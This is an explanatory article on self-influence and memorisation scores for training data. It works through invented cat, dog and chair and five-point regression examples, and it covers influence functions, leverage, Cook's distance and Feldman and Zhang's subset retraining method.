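# Self-influence: scoring training examples against themselves to find memorised, mislabelled and unusual data

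## Scoring a training example against itself

Self-influence is a score that measures how much a training example affects the trained model's result on that same example. For instance, a photograph has high self-influence if an image classifier labels it correctly after training on it but gets it wrong when retrained without it, and low self-influence if the classifier does about as well either way. People who work with data compute the score for every training example and review the examples from the highest score down, expecting to find wrong labels, unusual cases and memorised examples near the top.

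Self-influence is a form of data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to the data it learned from. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, motivate data attribution with networks that memorise private records, acquire vulnerabilities from a few poisoned examples, or rely on brittle shortcuts in the data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask the field's basic question, "what would happen if we did not have this training point". Self-influence is the special case in which the removed point is also the test point.

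### One classifier and its parts

Suppose a program learns to sort photographs into "cat", "dog" and "chair" from a training set of 10,000 photographs. Each photograph has a label, which is the answer somebody recorded for it. A photograph and its label together make one training example.

The classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a photograph, it returns a probability for each class. The loss uses those probabilities to measure the error on one example. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the recorded label. If the label is "cat" and the classifier gives "cat" 97%, the loss is 0.03. If it gives "cat" 5%, the loss is 3.00. The loss always uses the recorded label, even when that label is wrong.

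Training lowers the loss over the training set in small steps. At each step, the training program picks a few examples and computes the gradient of their loss, which measures how the loss changes as each parameter changes. It then moves the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The whole process is called a training run. Engineers commonly save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during the run.

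Two training runs on the same data end with somewhat different parameters, because each starts from different random parameters and goes through the examples in a different order. The effect of a training example is therefore ambiguous unless we specify how to treat this randomness. Chen and colleagues fix all of it, so that the same data always produces the same model, and study the example's effect on that model. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead take probabilities over the randomness, so their answer describes the training method in general. An example could have a large effect in one run and a much smaller effect on average.

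### The influence matrix

Now train the classifier once with example *i* in the training set and once without it, and look at the loss on example *j* each time. The influence of *i* on *j* is

influence(*i*, *j*) = (loss on *j* after training without *i*) − (loss on *j* after training with *i*).

A positive number means that including *i* lowers the loss on *j*, and a negative number means that it raises the loss. The influence matrix is the table of these numbers for all pairs, with a row for each example *i* and a column for each example *j*. Its diagonal, where *i* and *j* are the same example, holds the self-influences.

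Here is a 3-by-3 corner of such a matrix, with invented numbers. The first example is a photograph of an ordinary tabby, labelled "cat". The second is a photograph of a hairless sphynx cat, the only one in the training set, also labelled "cat". The third is a photograph of another ordinary tabby, mislabelled "chair".

| Example in training | Effect on tabby, "cat" | Effect on sphynx, "cat" | Effect on tabby, "chair" |
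|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby, "cat" | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Sphynx, "cat" | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| Tabby, "chair" | −0.02 | −0.01 | 2.89 |

The diagonal entries are 0.01, 1.00 and 2.89. Leaving the ordinary tabby out of training lowers the classifier's probability of "cat" for that photograph from 97% to 96%. Leaving out the sphynx lowers its probability of "cat" from 90% to 33%. Leaving out the third photograph lowers its probability of "chair" from 90% to 5%, which raises the loss from 0.11 to 3.00. The off-diagonal entries are small, and some are negative because training on a correctly labelled tabby makes the classifier slightly less likely to call a similar tabby a chair.

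Real influence matrices look similar, but messier. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, computed one for 1,500 question-and-answer records, using a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. The diagonal stood out clearly because self-influence tended to be larger than the other entries. The influence of one record on another varied widely and was sometimes negative.

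Papers use different signs and layouts, which makes them harder to compare. Koh and Liang measure how the loss changes as an example gets more weight in training, so a helpful example has a negative score. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, keep that sign, so the example with the strongest self-influence has the most negative score. Meeus and colleagues flip the sign so that positive means helpful, as do Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, who call helpful examples "proponents" and harmful ones "opponents". Chen and colleagues' matrix has its rows and columns the other way round. From here on, a positive score means that including an example in training lowers its own loss.

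For 10,000 photographs, the full matrix has 100 million entries and the diagonal has 10,000. The diagonal is appealing partly because it gives one number per example and doesn't require choosing a set of test photographs first. Leave-one-out retraining measures those numbers directly by training again without one example and comparing the two models, but it takes an extra run for every example. Most people therefore estimate the result, often with an influence function, a formula that uses gradients and the curvature of the loss instead of retraining.

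### Why a high score should mean something

If the other training examples already teach the classifier the label of a given photograph, removing that photograph changes little, and its self-influence is low. If they do not, but the trained classifier still gets the label right, it must have learned the label from the photograph itself, so removing the photograph changes a lot. A high score therefore marks an example that the rest of the data does not support.

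*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cat photograph labelled "chair". A model can fit this label in training, but a model that never saw the photograph would not call that cat a chair. The paper also has a toy example in which the training data consists of shapes. A model trained without two of the circles still gets them right, because several other circles remain in the data, but a model trained without one of the few stars gets that star wrong. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that when an example is "one of its kind", only training on that example brings its loss down.

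The argument leans on a few things that are easy to miss.

One is that the model fits the example. Modern networks usually do. Feldman and Zhang put typical training accuracy at 95 to 100%, and the examples that the networks fit include obvious outliers and wrong labels. But some training methods deliberately limit how much a model can learn from any single example. Differential privacy, for instance, mathematically guarantees that one person's data cannot change the outcome much. Under such a method, the classifier may call the third photograph a cat whether or not it trained on it. The loss is then high both times, so the difference is close to zero and the example gets a low score even though no other data supports its label. A high score, if it comes from real retraining, therefore shows that the rest of the data failed to supply the label, but a low score means either that the rest supplied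 it or that the model never learned it.

A training example can get support from other labels in the training set whether those labels are right or wrong. If the labeller believed that sphynx cats are dogs, and the set contains two hundred photographs of them, the wrong labels support each other and none stands out. A single sphynx labelled "cat" would probably get the high score instead. Mucsányi and colleagues note in a footnote that the argument that wrong labels score high assumes many correct labels, few wrong ones and no systematic mislabelling.

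Support also depends on the model. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes each class as a mixture of subpopulations, so that "bird" covers many species, from many angles, in foliage and against the sky. These subpopulations need not match categories a person would recognise, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. Training on one photograph may therefore do little to help the model classify another that looks similar to a person.

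### Memorised, mislabelled, atypical

An unsupported example could be any of these, and people slide between the words. They describe different things.

Whether an example is memorised depends on the model and how it was trained. In Feldman's definition, a model has memorised a label if it fits the label well "despite being hard to predict based on the rest of the dataset". He measures this with a memorisation score, the chance that a model predicts the label when it trained on the example minus the chance when it did not. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of the subject, define memorisation as an example's influence on its own prediction. This makes "high self-influence means memorised" true by definition when the score comes from retraining. The claim needs evidence if the score comes from an estimate that takes less compute, or if "memorised" means that the model can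 reproduce the example word for word. The review also separates memorisation from overfitting, a gap between a model's results on its training data and on new data. That gap is an average over the whole training set, so it cannot identify particular memorised examples.

Whether an example is mislabelled depends on its label and the truth, not on the model. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, found mislabelling hard to define in general. If every input has exactly one right label, any other label is wrong. But if 99% of inputs like a given one belong to one class and 1% to another, it is unclear whether an example with the 1% label is mislabelled. George, Nodet and colleagues count a label as wrong if its true probability falls below a threshold, but in practice nobody knows the true probability.

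Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) note in *Dissecting Sample Hardness* that people are more likely to mislabel a car as a truck than as a dog. A classifier trained without the photograph may already give "truck" a fair probability, so the truck label should score lower than the dog label.

An atypical example is a correctly labelled example with few similar examples in the training set, like the sphynx. Seedat and colleagues distinguish such examples from outliers, which fall outside the data's natural range, such as a photograph of a dog in a collection of handwritten digits. Triantafillou and colleagues also count mislabelled data as atypical, but the narrower definition used here excludes it. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) adds a category of "complex" examples, which come from groups that take more data or a more powerful model to learn. Presumably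 some of these also score high.

Memorised, mislabelled and atypical examples overlap only partly. The sphynx is atypical, and the classifier has memorised it to a fair degree. A tabby in a knitted hat might be just as rare in the data, but if the classifier would call it a cat without training on it, there is nothing to memorise. A tabby labelled "chair" is mislabelled, but a model that doesn't learn to predict "chair" for it has not memorised it. Feldman points out that when a mislabelled example has many similar neighbours, a model can infer the correct label from them, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

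An example can be memorised without being mislabelled or atypical. Suppose a dataset contains hundreds of photographs of cats asleep on chairs, half labelled "cat" and half labelled "chair". George and colleagues describe this kind of situation, where plenty of data is split evenly between two classes, and conclude that none of the examples should count as mislabelled. The photographs aren't rare either, but the rest of the data cannot predict which label a given one has, so a classifier that fits them all has memorised many of them.

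The score alone does not distinguish atypical examples from outliers or mislabelled ones. When Feldman and Zhang inspected the images with high memorisation scores, they found a mixture of all three. Feldman gives a theoretical reason to expect this, arguing that no algorithm can tell from a single example of its kind whether it comes from a group that will appear again, in which case memorising it improves later predictions, or from one so rare that memorising it gains nothing. *APEX* (2026) repeats a survey's warning that grouping the sources of memorisation together obscures its implications, because its effects on privacy and on accuracy on new data depend on whether it came from rarity or from noise.

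### What people want the list for

The most common use of self-influence is checking labels. George and colleagues describe wrong labels coming from paid annotators who vary in how well they follow the guidelines, search engines that return the wrong pictures for a query, and hand-written rules used in place of scarce experts in fields like fraud detection. Nobody can recheck a large training set by hand, so even a rough ranking that puts the likely mistakes near the top is useful. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the purpose of the ranking as helping experts prioritise their attention, and Garima and colleagues likewise assume that a person inspects the list.

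Zhu and Cangelosi tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, without planting any errors. They judged 16 of the 20 digits with the strongest self-influence to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. The ambiguous digits may be correctly labelled, as with a badly written 3 labelled "3", but the list is still useful for deciding which examples to check first.

Cleaning data also requires acting on the list, and the right action depends on the kind of example. A wrong label needs correcting. An outlier may be worth deleting. An atypical example should usually stay, and Seedat and colleagues say it may be necessary to collect more like it. Deleting the top of the list without checking it will remove the sphynx along with the mistakes and make the classifier worse at recognising sphynxes.

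The remaining uses concern memorisation itself, mainly because of the privacy risk. If a model's behaviour on a medical record depends heavily on having trained on that record, an outsider may be able to work out that the record was in the training set, or in some cases extract its contents. Meeus and colleagues also cite copyright and benchmark contamination, where test questions leak into the training data, as reasons to study what models memorise. *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022) tests whether networks memorise a private detail that appears in only one image. It chooses its test cases by first looking for images with high self-influence, where this memorisation was expected to happen most readily.

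Triantafillou and colleagues argue that when a person asks a company to remove their photograph from a trained model, the aim is to remove only the extra knowledge that came from training on that photograph. For the ordinary tabby there is almost none, because a model trained without the picture would still learn from the other tabbies to classify it as a cat.

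## Leverage and error: self-influence in linear regression

In linear regression, an exact formula gives every example's self-influence from a single fit, without retraining. The model predicts a number, such as the strength of a wooden beam, by multiplying each input (density, moisture) by a weight and adding the results. The weights are its parameters. Training uses least squares, which picks the weights that minimise the total squared error over the training set. This process has no randomness, so the same data always gives the same model.

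The residual *e* of an example is its recorded value minus the model's prediction. The loss in this section is *e*²/2, with the half included only to cancel a 2 in the derivatives.

### Five points and a line

Suppose the true rule is *y* = *x*, and we fit the single parameter θ of the model *y* = θ*x* to five examples. Four of them have *x* = 1. Three of these are correctly labelled *y* = 1, and the fourth is mislabelled *y* = 6. The fifth example is far from the rest, at *x* = 4, and is correctly labelled *y* = 4.

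For this model, the least-squares estimate of θ is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*², which is 25/20 = 1.25. The wrong label has raised it from 1.

The leverage *h* of an example is how much the model's prediction for that example rises when its recorded value rises by 1. Here *h* is *x*² divided by the sum of *x*² over all five examples, so it is 0.05 at *x* = 1 and 0.8 at *x* = 4. If we changed the fifth example's value from 4 to 5, the prediction for it would rise by 0.8.

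| Example | *x* | *y* | Prediction | Residual *e* | Leverage *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three ordinary ones | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| Mislabelled | 1 | 6 | 1.25 | 4.75 | 0.05 |
| Unusual but correct | 4 | 4 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 |

Leverage depends only on the inputs, so the mislabelled example has the same leverage as its three correct neighbours.

With several inputs, leverage comes from the hat matrix, so called because it turns the recorded values, *y*, into the predictions, written ŷ. If **X** is the table of inputs, with a row for each example, the hat matrix is **X**(**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹**X**ᵀ, and the leverages are its diagonal entries. Hoaglin and Welsch (1978), in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*, show that each leverage lies between 0 and 1 and that the leverages add up to the number of parameters, *p*. The average over *n* examples is therefore *p*/*n*,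 and their rule of thumb is to look closely at any example with more than twice that. In the five-point set the threshold is 0.4, and only the example at *x* = 4 exceeds it. An example with a leverage of exactly 1 in effect has its own parameter, and the model fits it perfectly whatever its recorded value.

Some writers use "self-influence" to mean leverage alone. *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) does this for neural networks, with a matrix analogous to the hat matrix. This reference covers a different quantity. Leverage contains no information about whether the label is surprising, so it would never pick out the example with *y* = 6.

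### The exact score

To find what happens when we remove an example, write *S* for the sum of *x*² over the whole training set. The sum of *xy* is then θ*S*. Without the example (*x*, *y*) these sums become *S* − *x*² and θ*S* − *xy*, and dividing the second by the first gives the new parameter. The example's new residual is *y* minus that parameter times *x*, which simplifies to

residual without the example = *e* / (1 − *h*).

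The same identity holds with any number of inputs. Removal therefore raises the example's loss from *e*²/2 to half the square of *e*/(1 − *h*), and the rise is

self-influence = (*e*²/2) × (1/(1 − *h*)² − 1).

The score is never negative. It is zero if the model predicts the example perfectly and the example's leverage is below 1, and it grows with the size of the residual and with the leverage.

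For the mislabelled example the formula gives 1.22, and refitting without that example confirms this. θ becomes 1, the prediction is 1 but the label is 6, and the loss rises from 11.28 to 12.5. For the unusual, correct example the formula gives 12.0. Without it θ rises to 2.25, the prediction at *x* = 4 is 9 but the label is 4, and the loss rises from 0.5 to 12.5. The ordinary examples score 0.003 each.

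So the correct example scores ten times as high as the mislabelled one, even though a model trained without the example in question would be wrong about it by exactly 5 in both cases. The scores differ because the line can move close to the far point at *x* = 4, where there is little other data to constrain it, but can hardly move towards the mislabelled point, where three neighbours hold it in place.

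The correct example owes its whole score to somebody else's mistake. If we fix or delete the *y* = 6 example, the fit becomes exactly θ = 1, the residual at *x* = 4 disappears, and the score drops from 12.0 to zero. If we instead delete the highest-scoring example, as a careless cleaner of data might, θ goes from 1.25 to 2.25 and the model gets much worse. A score describes an example in the company of the others, and it can change a good deal when they do. (Even a second copy of the correct example would bring its score down to 0.35.)

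### Cook's distance

Statisticians met this mixture of causes long before neural networks were common. An analyst in the 1970s had two numbers for each example, one for how badly the model fitted it and one for how unusual its inputs were, and no agreed way to decide which examples to worry about. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, combined them into what people now call Cook's distance, which measures how far the parameters move when the analyst deletes an example:

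*D* = (*t*²/*p*) × *h*/(1 − *h*).

Here *t* is the studentised residual, the residual divided by its standard error. Cook's distance and self-influence both depend on an example's residual and leverage, but Cook's distance concerns the whole fit, while self-influence concerns the loss on that one example.

Cook illustrated the problem with four imaginary examples that all have the same distance. Their studentised residuals were 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.2, and their leverages were 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Cook wrote that an analyst could reject the last two because their values are outlying, but not the first two, which might matter only because their inputs are unusual. In the five-point set, Cook's distance is 0.21 for the mislabelled example and 3.37 for the unusual one, so it ranks them in the same order as self-influence does.

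He also tried the measure on a well-known dataset that relates yearly employment to six economic variables from 1947 to 1962. The year 1951 had neither the largest studentised residual nor the highest leverage, but it had the largest distance, which combines the two. Cook remarked that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

Hoaglin and Welsch preferred to keep leverage and the residual separate, arguing that neither is enough alone and that combining them is a matter of judgement. This works well for the five points, where the mislabelled example has a large residual and low leverage, and the unusual one has a small residual and high leverage.

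This doesn't always work. Suppose instead that all four examples at *x* = 1 are correct and the far example is wrong, recorded as *y* = 9 instead of 4. Then θ is 2, and the far example has a residual of 1, a leverage of 0.8 and a self-influence of 12.0. The correct far example in the original set had the same leverage and self-influence, and its residual differed only in sign. The model fits an example that stands alone closely whether it is right or wrong, so a reviewer can't tell which it is from *e* or *h*.

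How often a correct example gets a high score also depends on the amount of data. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, study privacy attacks that guess from the loss whether a record was in the training set. They fix one example, draw all the others at random from a bell-shaped distribution, and work out how much the fixed example's loss rises on average when it is left out of training. The leading term is proportional to the example's leverage times its squared error, measured from the true line instead of the fitted one, and shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. For an example exactly on the true line, this term is zero. The remaining rise comes from noise in the other labels and shrinks roughly as 1/*n*². A five-point dataset therefore exaggerates the risk that a correct example gets a high score. The risk persists in larger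 datasets where some examples keep a high leverage, for instance because the model has nearly as many parameters as there are examples.

### The influence function

Most models have no formula like *e*/(1 − *h*), so people use an influence function instead. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot change much. In the 1970s Frank Hampel asked how fast an estimate changes when data at a particular point gets slightly more weight. *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1980) used a version of this to find examples that dominate a regression. Koh and Liang brought the formula to machine learning and credit it to *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982).

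Their derivation starts from the trained parameters, which minimise the average loss over the *n* examples. At a minimum the gradient of the average loss is zero. Now give one example a small extra weight ε. The parameters move by some amount Δ to a new minimum, where the two gradients must again cancel:

(gradient of the average loss) + ε × (gradient of the example's loss) = 0.

When ε is small, Δ is small too. The gradient of the average loss was zero before the move, so after it the gradient is approximately *H*Δ, where *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves. The example's own gradient, *g*, has barely changed. So *H*Δ + ε*g* ≈ 0, which gives

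Δ ≈ −ε *H*⁻¹*g*.

Each example starts with a weight of 1/*n*, so removing it means setting ε to −1/*n*. The parameters then move by about *H*⁻¹*g*/*n*. To get the change in the example's loss, multiply that movement by the gradient:

self-influence ≈ *g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g* / *n*.

The gradient appears twice because we remove an example and then measure the loss on that same example. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as capturing the "resistance" of the other training points. If the example pushes the parameters in a direction that barely changes the loss on the other examples, the curvature is low, so the parameters move a long way and the score is high.

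In the one-parameter model, *g* is −*ex* and *H* is the average of *x*². The *n*s cancel, leaving *e*²*x*² divided by the sum of *x*², which is *e*²*h*. With several inputs the result is also *e*²*h*. For the five points, the formula gives 1.13 for the mislabelled example and 0.80 for the unusual one, so the mislabelled example now ranks first. That order happens to suit label checking, but it is wrong about the effect of removing each example.

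### Why the formula underrates unusual examples

The formula makes two approximations, and both fail at high leverage.

The influence formula uses the curvature of the loss with the example still in the training set. The example at *x* = 4 supplies 16 of the 20 units in the sum of *x*², so removing it removes most of the curvature. The formula predicts that θ will move by 0.2, but it moves by 1. In general, the true movement is 1/(1 − *h*) times the predicted one. Correcting for this gives a self-influence of *e*²*h*/(1 − *h*).

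The formula also assumes that the loss rises linearly as the parameters move. But squared error gets steeper as the residual grows, and here the residual grows from 1 to 5. Correcting for this as well gives the exact score.

| Example | *e*²*h* | *e*²*h*/(1 − *h*) | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ordinary one | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Mislabelled | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.22 |
| Unusual but correct | 0.80 | 4.00 | 12.00 |

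At a leverage of 0.05, all three columns nearly agree. At 0.8, the exact score is fifteen times the influence function's. The first correction restores the order of the examples, but the exact score is still three times the corrected one.

I would not dismiss the reversal as an artefact of invented data.

 Hoaglin and Welsch's paper has a worked example with ten wooden beams, in which the model predicts strength from specific gravity and moisture content. Their published residuals and leverages are enough to compute both scores. These are the three beams with the highest exact self-influence:

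| Beam | Residual *e* | Leverage *h* | *e*²*h* | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.444 | 0.418 | 0.082 | 0.192 |
| 4 | −0.167 | 0.604 | 0.017 | 0.075 |
| 6 | 0.450 | 0.148 | 0.030 | 0.038 |

Beam 4 has an unusual combination of gravity and moisture, and the model fits it fairly well. Removing beam 4 raises its own loss twice as much as removing beam 6 raises beam 6's loss, yet the influence function gives beam 6 a much higher score.

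In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) tested the first correction on larger problems. They trained logistic regression, a linear model that predicts a probability, on images, emails and sound recordings, then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the effect of removal on the loss and the predictions. Dividing each example's estimate by 1 − *h*, where *h* is a version of leverage suited to logistic regression, brought the estimates close to the refitted results with almost no extra computation.

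The same problem occurs with wrong labels. When Rubinstein and Hopkins added a photograph of a car labelled "truck" to the training set, the ordinary formula underestimated how much removing it would change the model's prediction for that photograph. The model had 2,048 inputs and about 9,600 training examples, so the average leverage could be as high as 0.21, and the correction could matter even for examples that were not especially unusual. The ordinary and corrected estimates agreed when there were far more examples than inputs, or when a strong penalty on large weights kept any one example from changing the model much.

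### What the derivation assumes

Least squares meets two conditions that neural networks usually break. The derivation sets the gradient of the average loss to zero, which is true only if training has reached the minimum. It also inverts the Hessian, which is safe if the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction like a single bowl with one lowest point. (The loss must be smooth enough to have second derivatives, too.)

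Engineers often stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, and its loss surface has many valleys and nearly flat directions. The inverse Hessian is very large where the surface is nearly flat and does not exist where it is exactly flat. Where the surface curves downwards, the formula can give an example a negative self-influence, as if training on the example had raised its loss. Training on an example cannot raise its loss if training finds the lowest point both with and without that example.

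Koh and Liang's remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. They tested it on a network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged after 500,000 training steps, and the predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test digit had a correlation of 0.86. This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. They measured the actual changes by removing each example and training for another 30,000 steps from the existing parameters, so the network was unlikely to reach a different minimum. They also measured each example's influence on a test digit rather than on itself, and the leverage problem is less severe in that case.

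K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, inverted the Hessian exactly for a small image classifier and found that small changes in the damping changed the scores a lot. They also argue that the effect of removing one example makes sense as a definition of influence only for convex problems. In a network, a different starting point or order of data can change the model more than removing the example does. This is a strong objection to comparing a single pair of training runs. It is weaker against Feldman and Zhang's approach of averaging over many runs, which takes a lot of computing but requires neither a convex loss nor training to a minimum.

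## Memorisation measured by retraining with and without an example

Feldman's memorisation score does not depend on the luck of a single training run, because it compares two probabilities instead of two models. For example *i* it is

mem(*i*) = P(model predicts the label of *i* after training with *i*) − P(model predicts the label of *i* after training without *i*).

Each probability is the share of a very large number of training runs in which the classifier's top answer for the photograph is the recorded label. This differs from the probability that a single classifier assigns to a class, so a classifier that gives "cat" 51% for the sphynx counts the same as one that gives it 99%.

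The score is self-influence with a cruder loss. Give a classifier a loss of 1 if its top answer differs from the recorded label, and 0 if it matches. The average loss over many runs is then 1 minus the probability of predicting the label, so

(average loss without *i*) − (average loss with *i*) = (1 − P without) − (1 − P with) = P with − P without = mem(*i*).

Measuring self-influence by accuracy misses small effects. Leaving the ordinary tabby out of training lowered its "cat" probability from 97% to 96%, a self-influence of 0.01 in loss. The top answer is "cat" either way, so the effect on accuracy is 0. Accuracy also caps the score at 1, while a difference in loss has no upper limit. Feldman expects negative scores to be rare with practical training methods, and regards a label as memorised when its score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5.

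He also proves that the mean score, taken over all the examples and over random draws of the dataset, equals the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data. This is because a training example is new to a model trained without it. These two accuracies are therefore enough to estimate how much a network memorises in total, but finding out which examples account for it takes much more computation.

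### Why one example at a time is too slow

Models trained on the full dataset can give the "with" probability for every example at once. The "without" probability needs a separate batch of models for each example, trained without that example. A probability estimated from *k* runs has a standard error of up to 0.5/√*k*, so reaching a standard error of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs per example, or *n*/σ² runs for *n* examples.

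Feldman and Zhang estimate that measuring memorisation for 50,000 examples by retraining with and without each one would take millions of runs to reach a standard error below 0.1. CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, has 50,000 training examples. Training their network on it took 160 passes of about 90 seconds each, or about four hours on one graphics processor. A million such runs would take more than 450 years on that processor.

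### Random subsets

Feldman and Zhang avoid most of this cost by leaving out many examples at a time:

1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a model on it.
2. Repeat with a fresh random subset each time. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST.
3. For each example, divide the models into those that trained on it and those that did not.
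4. Work out the share of each group that predicts the example's label, and subtract.

Every model is now used to score every example. The number of runs still depends on how precise the scores need to be, but no longer on the number of examples.

Suppose we do this for the 10,000 photographs of cats, dogs and chairs, and train 2,000 classifiers on 7,000 photographs each. The sphynx will be in the training data of about 1,400 classifiers and missing from about 600. Say that 1,330 of the 1,400 label it "cat" (95%), and so do 180 of the 600 (30%). Its memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. The standard error is

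√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,400 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 600) ≈ 0.02,

so the true value probably lies between 0.61 and 0.69. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. To match this precision directly, we would have to train about 600 classifiers without the sphynx and another 600 without each of the other 9,999 photographs, which is six million in all.

The training sets of the 1,400 classifiers differ from those of the 600 in many photographs besides the sphynx. This does little harm because the training sets were drawn at random, as patients are assigned at random in a clinical trial. Neither group gets systematically more tabbies, for example, so these differences average out.

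Feldman and Zhang prove an error bound that holds for any dataset and training method. If *t* is the number of models and *p* is the smaller of the two fractions (here 0.3), the expected squared error is at most 1/(*pt*) + 1/((1 − *p*)*t*), plus a term that is negligible for thousands of models. This gives a typical error of at most 0.035 for 4,000 models and 0.049 for 2,000. The real errors are smaller, partly because the proof uses only half of the models for each probability, while the actual procedure uses all of them for both.

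The method estimates the average score over random 70% subsets, which can differ from the score in the full dataset. Larger subsets would be closer to the full dataset but would leave fewer models trained without each example. With 99% subsets, only 40 of 4,000 models would lack a given photograph. With 70% subsets, the CIFAR-100 networks reached 72.3% accuracy on new photographs, compared with about 76% after training on everything. Since the average score equals the gap between accuracy on training photographs and accuracy on new ones, the 70% scores are probably about 0.04 too high on average. The bias is larger for an example with only one very similar example in the dataset, because that similar example is missing from 30% of the subsets.

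The method still takes a lot of computation. At the training times Feldman and Zhang give, the 4,000 CIFAR-100 models would take one graphics processor almost two years, and the 2,000 ImageNet models would take a machine with eight processors about eleven years. They also tried a shortcut, in which they trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except its final layer, and then trained only new final layers on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster but found only 38 examples with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method. The frozen layers had already trained on every photograph, so even the models meant to exclude an example had been partly trained on it. Any method that uses less computation has to avoid this problem. The result also suggests that most of the memorisation happens before the final layer.

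### How much image classifiers memorise

About 32% of ImageNet's training photographs, roughly 400,000, had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 examples, or 36% of the training set, scored above 0.25. Feldman and Zhang found that memorisation plays a much smaller role on MNIST. They attribute this to the low variety of the handwritten digits and the large number of examples of each. MNIST has about 6,000 examples per class, compared with 500 in CIFAR-100.

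Later estimates with other networks follow the same pattern. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) used only 100 models per dataset and found average scores of 0.01 on MNIST, 0.08 on house numbers photographed from the street, and 0.23 on CIFAR-10, which has photographs like those in CIFAR-100 but only ten classes. With 100 models, the standard error of the sphynx's score would be 0.09, so the estimates are good enough for averages but rather noisy for individual photographs. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) found that increasing the number of classes raises the average score.

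Few researchers have repeated the experiment at its original scale. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) proposes a substitute that needs little compute and no retraining, and checks it against the CIFAR-100 scores that Feldman and Zhang published in 2020. Feldman and Zhang say the networks they used were not state of the art even then. A network that still fits its training data but does better on new photographs must have lower scores on average, so the 32% and 36% figures depend on the networks as well as the datasets.

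### Testing the definition on hard cases

Here are the sphynx and three more photographs from the same invented experiment, in which, for each photograph, 1,400 classifiers trained on it and 600 did not.

| Photograph and label | Predict the label after training on it | Predict the label without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphynx, "cat" | 1,330 (95%) | 180 (30%) | 0.65 |
| Dog with a random label, "chair" | 1,372 (98%) | 6 (1%) | 0.97 |
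| Tabby labelled "chair", never fitted | 14 (1%) | 6 (1%) | 0.00 |
| Ordinary tabby, "cat" | 1,386 (99%) | 588 (98%) | 0.01 |

The dog's randomly drawn label has no support in the other photographs, so the score is correctly close to 1. The draw had a one in three chance of giving the label "dog", and the score would then correctly be near 0, because the other dogs support that label.

If every label in a dataset is random, no method can predict an unseen label better than chance, so the average memorisation score is the training accuracy minus chance accuracy, which is 1 divided by the number of classes. Feldman cites networks that fit over 90% of ImageNet's photographs after researchers randomised all the labels. Their average memorisation score must therefore have been about 0.9 or higher.

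The tabby labelled "chair" scores 0 because the classifiers never learn the label, which can happen under differential privacy. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, adding one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 2.7 (ignoring a small additive allowance). If 1% of classifiers call the tabby a chair without training on it, at most about 2.7% can do so after training on it, so the score is at most about 0.017.

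The ordinary tabby and the tabby that no classifier fits both score about 0. Both shares are worth recording because they distinguish the two tabbies. The shares sum to 1.97 for the ordinary tabby and 0.02 for the other.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that the score does not measure memorisation. When networks fit nearly everything, the share of models that get an example right after training on it is always close to 1, so the score is 1 minus the chance that a model gets the example right without training on it. On this view, the score measures how well the model generalises to that example. Two very similar photographs, unlike anything else in the data, would both score low even if the network had memorised both. The paper's own measure, based on how accurately a network can predict randomly assigned labels, showed no correlation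 with Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100.

The arithmetic is right, and Feldman and Zhang make the same observation about networks that fit their data. But the objection has more to do with the two meanings of "memorised" than with a fault in the score. The score measures whether a prediction depends on having trained on the example, not whether the parameters hold a record of it. Dependence matters to someone who wants to know what deleting a photograph would change. A company worried that its model could reproduce a customer's data also needs to know about the record, and a low score does not rule one out.

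### Language models

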